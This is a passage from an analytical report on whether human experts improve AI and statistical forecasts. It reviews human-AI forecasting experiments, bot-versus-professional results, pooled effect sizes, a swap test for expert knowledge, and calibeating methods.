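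*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports that SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group of people who had no machine forecasts. That is an easier standard than beating the best model alone, since the competition's best model later beat the tie-breaking rule that Berger and colleagues tested on some of the same data. Another project of the time came closer to the harder standard by letting people pick their own set of comparable past events and look up how often the outcome had occurred. Their forecasts beat those of statistical models.

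In the experiment in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, people who had a language model as an assistant made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model. Even an assistant that gave deliberately poor advice helped. But the experiment compared people only with other people, so it can't show whether they forecast better than the assistant would have alone.

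*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) did include the models' own forecasts. In this pilot study, students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 each used one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, and then each member made a separate forecast. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so someone who always says 50% scores 25.

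| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly took over the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Average of the four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Each of the two best models alone | – | 4.6 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

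The nine people who reasoned back and forth scored better than any of the models. Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market, though their score of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The nine who checked a prior guess scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

These results don't show that reasoning back and forth improved the forecasts, because Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, by how they had worked. The successful nine also scored much higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives, so they might have forecast well with any method. They could also have looked up the market's price, because the questions were live and the paper doesn't mention any rule against it.

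The results look worse in a comparison that doesn't depend on the sorting. The 42 people with a model averaged about 13.6 (calculated from the table), which is only a little better than people without AI and more than twice as bad as the models alone. An organisation that gave everyone a model would have got much better forecasts by using the model's forecasts instead.

Even these figures need to be replicated, and Ming is preparing a replication. The 35 people without AI had unusually similar scores. The 95% interval for their average, 14.4 to 15.0, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 between people, but luck would normally make scores on ten questions vary by several points. Ming also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible because a Brier score is an average of squared numbers.

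In a separate group of 30 people, Ming tried a model that asks questions but never gives answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% in the main study, and those people scored 4.2. People who would otherwise have copied the answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Nearly everyone disliked using the model.

### Will a published finding replicate?

Researchers who judge whether a result in their own field will hold up are closer to the experts this report is about. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had 97 researchers trade in prediction markets on 30 published claims, five from each of six fields. Other teams had already tried to replicate the claims but had not yet published the results. A contract paid out if the claim had replicated, so its closing price can be read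 as the probability that it had.

Trading programs also took part in the markets, which ran in April 2023. Chakravorti and colleagues had trained them on 402 earlier replications, using features of each paper such as its statistics, authors and journal. The programs were not language models. The researchers taking part could read the papers for two days before the markets opened.

The paper measures error as the average distance between the price and the outcome. By that measure, markets with both people and programs were more accurate than the programs alone in economics, sociology, psychology and political science, and less accurate in marketing and education. Only the first three fields also had a market with people alone. The table shows Brier scores calculated from the closing prices in the paper.

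| Who traded | 15 claims with a people-only market | All 30 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs alone | 0.262 | 0.249 |
| Researchers alone | 0.244 | – |
| Both together | 0.258 | 0.246 |

Across all 30 claims, adding researchers hardly helped, and both kinds of market were about as accurate as guessing 50% every time. The programs priced every claim above 50% and were right on 17 of them. The joint markets were right on 16.

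On the 15 claims where a three-way comparison is possible, researchers did best without the programs. Their lead may be larger than it looks, because the paper gives one sociology price as 0.23 but counts it as a prediction that the claim would replicate. If the price was 0.77, the researchers' score would be 0.208. Fifteen claims are too few to settle anything, but they give no sign that people and programs forecast better together. The researchers seem to have been the better forecasters here, and mixing the programs' bets with theirs made the forecast worse.

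### Showing the model a human forecast

An organisation could also give people's judgment to a language model and let the model decide what to do with it. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos tried this with small models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025). Each of their 1,613 examples pairs a question from the forecasting website Metaculus with a news story. They measured how closely the change in a model's forecast after it read the story followed the change in the human crowd's forecast.

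Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement, even though the models were scored against that same forecast and could have done well by copying it. This may have more to do with the models being small than with the value of human forecasts, and today's leading models are far more capable.

The same models did better when they didn't have to give a number. One of them matched the crowd's direction 49% of the time when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. It matched 34% of the time when Yuan and colleagues inferred the direction from the probabilities it gave before and after the news. Like the demand planners, it could often give the right direction for a change but not the right size.

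### Bots against professionals

Human checking was easier to justify when people were clearly the better forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on questions from the second half of 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of 334 questions, but it trailed a group of proven forecasters. Lu extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up with these forecasters before May 2027.

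They seem to have done so about a year early. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots are automated systems that usually run one or more language models and search the news, and they can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
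| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the difference between professionals and bots in the latest season was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The best individual professionals still have a small lead, since four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

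The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison on ForecastBench, which found likely parity, supports the same conclusion. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone in 2024 and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply in the same way to Metaculus, whose professionals and bots forecast new questions each season.

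Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The systems that do this are mostly specialised, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A person who checks forecasts from one of the leading systems is now usually no better at forecasting than the system.

### Does a joint forecast beat the bots?

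A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when, for forecasts that combine two sources like this:

combined forecast = first forecast + w × (second forecast − first forecast)

Let A be the average squared gap between the two forecasts, and let D be how much worse the second one's Brier score is. Their result can then be rearranged to give

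best w = (A − D) / (2A)

reduction in Brier score = (A − D)² / (4A)

So the second forecaster should get some weight whenever D is smaller than A. Suppose a bot has a Brier score of 0.12, an expert has 0.15, and their forecasts typically differ by 25 percentage points. D is 0.03 and A is 0.0625, so the best weight on the expert is 26%, which gives a combined score of about 0.116. If their forecasts typically differed by only 15 points, A would be 0.0225, which is less than D, and any weight on the expert would make the forecast worse.

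For two equally accurate forecasters, D is zero, so a plain average beats both of them unless they always agree. The same is true of the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses. The professionals and the bots are now about equally accurate, and they disagree. In spring, Metaculus found that the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. An average of the two teams' forecasts would therefore probably have beaten either team.

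Metaculus compared the teams in spring but didn't score them together. The gain from combining them might also be small, and averaging several bots achieves some of it without any people. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the team worse.

Tests with older models show that combining AI forecasts with existing ones can improve accuracy. In *AIA Forecaster*, the AI system did slightly worse than the market price on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, but an average of the two did better than the price. Tiwari and colleagues found the same on 4,974 questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical sources. The best of their four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Combining all four models with those forecasts still beat the existing forecasts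 alone by 3.35%, after the researchers had corrected their calibration. On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar, but the uncertainty range included zero.

The models helped less where more people took part. Their total weight in the combined forecast averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If the chance of an interest-rate cut is 70% according to a small market and 55% according to the models, the combined forecast would be 67%. With a large market, it would stay close to 70%.

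When a model saw the existing forecast before making its own, the improvement it could bring fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Tiwari and colleagues tested this only on models, but the comparison of tie-breakers with people who saw the AI's answer supports the same conclusion. An organisation that wants an expert's criticism of a bot should probably ask for the expert's own forecast before showing them the bot's.

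In these tests the people, or the market, were the stronger forecasters. The most direct test with a stronger model found no gain. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) had language models and people predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. They only had to say which of two projects would raise more, or rank the projects. The people were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees.

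The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the final one, compared with 0.74 for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average of the two rankings reached only 0.67. Giving the investor's ranking less weight would have raised that, but probably not above the model's own figure. The three correlations imply that the two rankings had a correlation of roughly 0.58 with each other. If so, even the best weights, chosen in hindsight, would have reached only about 0.74, because most of what the investor knew was already reflected in the model's ranking.

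Thirty projects are a small sample, and the investors and the model had the same project descriptions, so the investors had less to add than a planner with private news about a warehouse would. Csaszar and colleagues also combined the rankings only after everyone had finished, so nobody could criticise the model's reasoning or make it reconsider. No published study appears to have had domain experts challenge the reasoning of a current leading bot in this way and then compared the revised forecasts with the bot's original ones.

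Expert criticism may be most useful on questions where a bot can't build a track record. Alexander's first example of what remains untested is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won, and one election can't show whether the forecast was right. People can still examine the reasoning, but nobody has shown that they can tell which reasoning leads to accurate forecasts.

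## Pooled results and a test of whether an expert adds information

Experiments on combining people with models have had conflicting results, and many of them were small. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

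### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

To compare such different tasks, the researchers used an effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation of performance, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
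| --- | --- | --- |
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row suggests that adding an expert who forecasts worse than a model can make the result worse than the model's alone. In that row's experiments, the combination beat the person by 0.74 but trailed the AI by 0.54, so adding a person reduced the AI's lead over the person by roughly two-fifths.

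Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. One set of experiments they cite fits this explanation. People used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

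The experiments predate today's models, but newer experiments have had similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Its run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the rest couldn't show whether adding a person improved on it.

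### How far this applies to scoring

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Demand planners work this way too. The pooled results therefore provide little evidence about using an expert only to score forecasts, where a program uses the scores and can give them little weight if they have been unreliable.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a sizeable loss. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so the association is only a reason to run better experiments.

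Combining independent answers by a rule, as in the confirmation tree, also avoids leaving the final decision to one person who has seen the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written medical cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes.

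### Swapping forecasts between similar cases

A company can't learn from a pooled average whether its own planner is worth consulting. Comparing the planner's accuracy with the model's isn't enough either, because a less accurate planner may still know something useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such knowledge.

Suppose two products look identical in the model's data, and the planner gives them different forecasts. If the planner has no other relevant information, it is a matter of luck which product got the higher forecast. Swapping the two forecasts should then be as likely to reduce the planner's error as to increase it. The test works as follows:

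1. Pair past cases whose data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the expert's two forecasts if it lands heads. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Calculate the expert's total error after the swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have a smaller error than the real one, settling ties by a coin toss.

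A very small share means the expert's forecasts fit the outcomes better than luck would explain. The p-value is this share plus 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of shuffled versions.

Here is an invented example with five pairs of products. The model gets the same data for both products in a pair, so it gives them the same forecast.

| Model's forecast for both | Actual sales | Planner's forecasts | Planner's squared error | Squared error after a swap |
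| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 and 110 | 140 and 150 | 4,100 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 180 and 220 | 240 and 270 | 6,100 | 8,500 |
| 300 | 290 and 310 | 330 and 370 | 5,200 | 6,800 |
| 400 | 380 and 410 | 450 and 460 | 7,400 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 470 and 520 | 540 and 560 | 6,500 | 8,500 |

Every swap increases the error. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and the real one has the lowest error. A planner without private information would achieve that about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

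### Why a less accurate expert can pass

This planner passes the test with a total squared error of 29,300, almost ten times the model's 3,000. The reason is that the planner's forecasts are all too high, by 53 units on average, and the test ignores a constant error of this kind. Swapping two forecasts changes their total squared error by

2 × (difference between the outcomes) × (difference between the forecasts)

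where both differences are taken in the same order. Adding 53 units to every forecast leaves the differences unchanged. What matters is whether the planner gave the higher forecast to the product that sold more.

Subtracting 53 units from every forecast would fix this planner's numbers, but some experts can pass the test even though no such correction would make them as accurate as an algorithm. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the outcome is the sum of a public number, a private number available only to the expert, and random noise. The expert notices only whether each number is positive or negative, and adds some noise to the forecast. For some distributions of these numbers, an algorithm that uses only the public number is more accurate than the expert, even after the best linear correction. The expert can still pass because their forecasts contain information about the private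 number, which the algorithm doesn't have.

### Doctors and a risk score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. It leaves out other relevant facts, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

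The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these patients who were admitted at first, and specificity is the share of the others who were sent home.

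| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Simple cutoffs were more accurate than the doctors, partly because the doctors were cautious and sent home very few patients who needed care. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would not have changed the number of mistakes, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, a swap would have added mistakes 42 times and removed them twice. If a swap were equally likely to add or remove mistakes, a result this lopsided would occur less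 than once in a billion times.

The result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send home a patient in danger than to admit one needlessly, because each swap that matters adds or removes one mistake of each kind.

So the doctors knew something that the nine characteristics didn't show. But the p-value doesn't measure how much their knowledge could improve the predictions, and most of the pairs provided no evidence either way.

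### When the test can mislead

The test needs close pairs. If the model's data show that one product in a pair is slightly more promising, the planner may give it the higher forecast for that reason alone. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting false alarms. Let L be the number of pairs, and let ε be the furthest that the true chance of a swap in any pair is from 50% when the expert has no private information. At significance level α,

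chance of a false alarm ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1)

With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, a test at the 5% level could give false alarms almost 15% of the time.

Close pairs also become rarer as the number of inputs grows. In the researchers' proof, the gap within pairs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of inputs. By that formula, a company with nine continuous inputs would need 2⁹ = 512 times as many cases to halve the gap.

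One way around this is to pair cases by the model's forecast alone. When the researchers paired patients by their Glasgow-Blatchford scores, 36 swaps added mistakes and three removed them. This version tests whether the expert adds anything to that particular model. But an expert could pass it just by making better use of the data the model already has, in which case a better model might do the same without the expert.

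The expert's forecast must also not affect the outcome. If a planner's high forecast leads the company to stock more of a product, the product may sell more because it never runs out. The planner could then pass the test without knowing anything. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change students' results. In that version, a pass shows that the advisers' actions predict students' later results in ways that the college's records can't explain. This is necessary for the advice to be well targeted, but not sufficient.

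Even when an expert adds information, it may not change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) defines the value of consulting an expert as the average loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing the expert's opinion. Suppose a shop orders an extra pallet whenever the chance of strong demand is above one in six. If the model's forecast is 60% and the planner's opinion could only move it to 40% or 80%, the shop will order the pallet either way, so the opinion has no value for that decision.

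They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using 25 combinations of radiologist and condition (five of each). On average, the radiologists' readings made the AI model's probabilities considerably more accurate. But when the researchers counted a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed illness, the estimated value of the readings for decisions was zero in 18 of the 25 combinations. An organisation that uses the same forecast for many decisions will more often benefit from a small improvement in accuracy.

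### Testing scores instead of forecasts

The swapping test can be adapted to an expert who only scores forecasts, but the scores have to be swapped between products. If they were shuffled among the candidate forecasts for one product, a planner who simply prefers paths near the middle of the model's range might pass without adding anything to the model.

A company could pair products that have similar forecasts and similar ranges from the model. For each product, the planner would score the default forecast and a high path, such as the model's 80% path. The planner's preference is the high path's score minus the default's. The company would then swap these preferences within pairs and check whether the real ones fit actual sales better than the swapped ones. One suitable measure of fit is the total of

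planner's preference × (actual sales − default forecast)

Because a higher total is better here, the company would count the shuffled versions with a higher total than the real one. The proof works with any measure of fit, although a poor choice makes real knowledge harder to detect. A planner who always has the same preference for the middle path gains nothing from this version, because swapping equal preferences leaves the total unchanged.

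Alur and colleagues did not try this version, which could require scoring many pairs. If the planner's preference is right in 60% of the pairs where a swap matters, the company needs about 150 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the planner's knowledge at the 5% significance level. If the preference is right in 80% of them, fewer than 20 pairs are enough.

### Replacing the expert's numbers with running averages

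If the planner passes the test, a company can turn the planner's knowledge into a better forecast with a method Foster and Hart call calibeating. It keeps the way the expert sorts cases but replaces the expert's numbers. Whenever the expert gives a forecast, a program finds the earlier cases with the same forecast and uses the share of them in which the event happened. If a planner has said 90% on 20 earlier occasions and the event happened on 12 of them, the program replaces the next 90% with 60%.

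The name comes from beating a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of the calibration term. For an expert who has used m different labels over t forecasts, the guarantee is

program's Brier score ≤ expert's refinement term + m(ln t + 1)/t

The refinement term is the score the expert would have had if someone had chosen the best number for each label in hindsight. The imaginary expert whose 90% forecasts came true 60% of the time would therefore end up close to 0.165 instead of 0.29. The guarantee holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one designed to defeat the method. But the refinement term itself may get worse if the planner starts to use "90%" for a different kind of case.

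The last term is the extra error from learning as the forecasts come in. Foster and Hart show that adding one made-up case, whose outcome is halfway between yes and no, to each label's record cuts this term to a quarter of its size. The table shows the size of the term for an expert who uses five labels.

| Forecasts so far | Running average | With a pretend case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.280 | 0.070 |
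| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

These are worst cases, and the actual figures will often be lower. Still, with only 100 forecasts, the guarantee is too weak to be very useful.

The labels don't have to be numbers. Foster and Hart give "a nice day" as an example, and a planner's ratings of "plausible" and "implausible" would work too. So the method suits experts who can sort cases but can't attach good probabilities to them.

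The same theorem covers quantities within a fixed range, so a company could use it to correct a sales model. A planner would mark each of the model's forecasts as too low, about right or too high. For each label, a program would keep a running average of actual sales minus the forecast, and add that average to the next forecast with the same label. If sales of products marked "too low" have averaged 36 units above the forecast, the program would add 36 units to the next forecast marked "too low".

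In the long run, the corrected forecasts can't have a higher mean squared error than the model's own, because the best correction in hindsight is at least as good as no correction. But learning the correction adds error that grows with the square of the range of possible misses, so this added error can take a long time to become small if the model is sometimes wrong by thousands of units.

### Sorting by the model and the expert together

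To improve on a model's probability forecasts, the program can sort cases by the model's forecast and the expert's label together. For cases where the model's forecast is 50%, for example, the program would keep one average for those the planner marks "likely" and another for those marked "unlikely". In the long run, the resulting forecasts are at least as accurate as either source with its numbers corrected, and they can be more accurate than both.

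In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach. They group cases that no model from a chosen set can usefully tell apart, and use the expert's judgment to separate cases within each group. In the hospital data, they needed only seven groups for a set of simple decision trees. The doctors' decisions added information to every tree in the set.

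Sorting by both the model's forecast and the expert's label slows learning because each combination needs its own average. Ten forecast levels and three labels make 30 averages. After 1,000 forecasts, the worst-case loss from learning them is 0.24, or 0.06 with the pretend cases, which is more than the gain many experts could offer.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster method. The program corrects each forecaster separately, then combines the corrected forecasts with a standard algorithm for following whichever source has done best. Extra forecasters then add very little error while the program learns. But the method guarantees only that the result will be about as good as the better of the two corrected sources. For the imaginary model and expert, that means a score of 0.165, while sorting by both would eventually reach 0.14. A company that wants complementarity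 may therefore have to accept the slower method of sorting by both.

The running averages may themselves be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart fix this with a version that chooses its forecasts partly at random. For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues achieve calibration while accuracy still improves as fast as any method can guarantee. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) guarantees both properties after a number of forecasts that grows with the inverse cube of the permitted calibration error, so halving that error takes about eight times as many forecasts.

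### Combining experts who are already calibrated

An organisation may want to combine several experts' forecasts without losing what its best expert knows. In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) look for a combined forecast that is calibrated and no less informative than a chosen expert's. "No less informative" means that anyone who uses the combined forecast can expect to do at least as well as with that expert's, whatever decision they face.

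The example has three equally common types of case and two calibrated experts. The first can't tell types A and B apart, and the second can't tell B and C apart. The Brier scores and the row for the plain average are calculated from the example.

| Forecast | Type A | Type B | Type C | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Second expert | 10% | 60% | 60% | 0.190 |
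| Plain average of the two | 20% | 45% | 65% | 0.188 |
| Tang and Zhang's combination | 10% | 50% | 70% | 0.183 |

The combination comes from algebra. The second expert is calibrated, so the event happens in 10% of type A cases. The first expert's forecast means that A and B average 30%, so B must be 50%. The first expert also gives 70% for C. The plain average beats both experts too, but it isn't calibrated, since it gives 20% for type A cases, where the event happens 10% of the time.

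Larger problems often don't have such a simple solution. Tang and Zhang prove that a computer can find a suitable combination efficiently if the combined forecast is allowed to be partly random, so that identical cases sometimes get different forecasts. If identical cases must always get the same forecast, the problem is NP-hard even with two experts, which means no known method solves every large version of the problem quickly.

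The method also requires more knowledge than most companies have. The experts must be calibrated, so their forecasts may need correcting first. The company must know how common each type of case is and how often each expert gives each forecast for that type. The types must also include everything the experts know that affects the outcome. The method could use a planner's news about a warehouse limit only if the company had already made "product in a warehouse with a shipping limit" one of its types.
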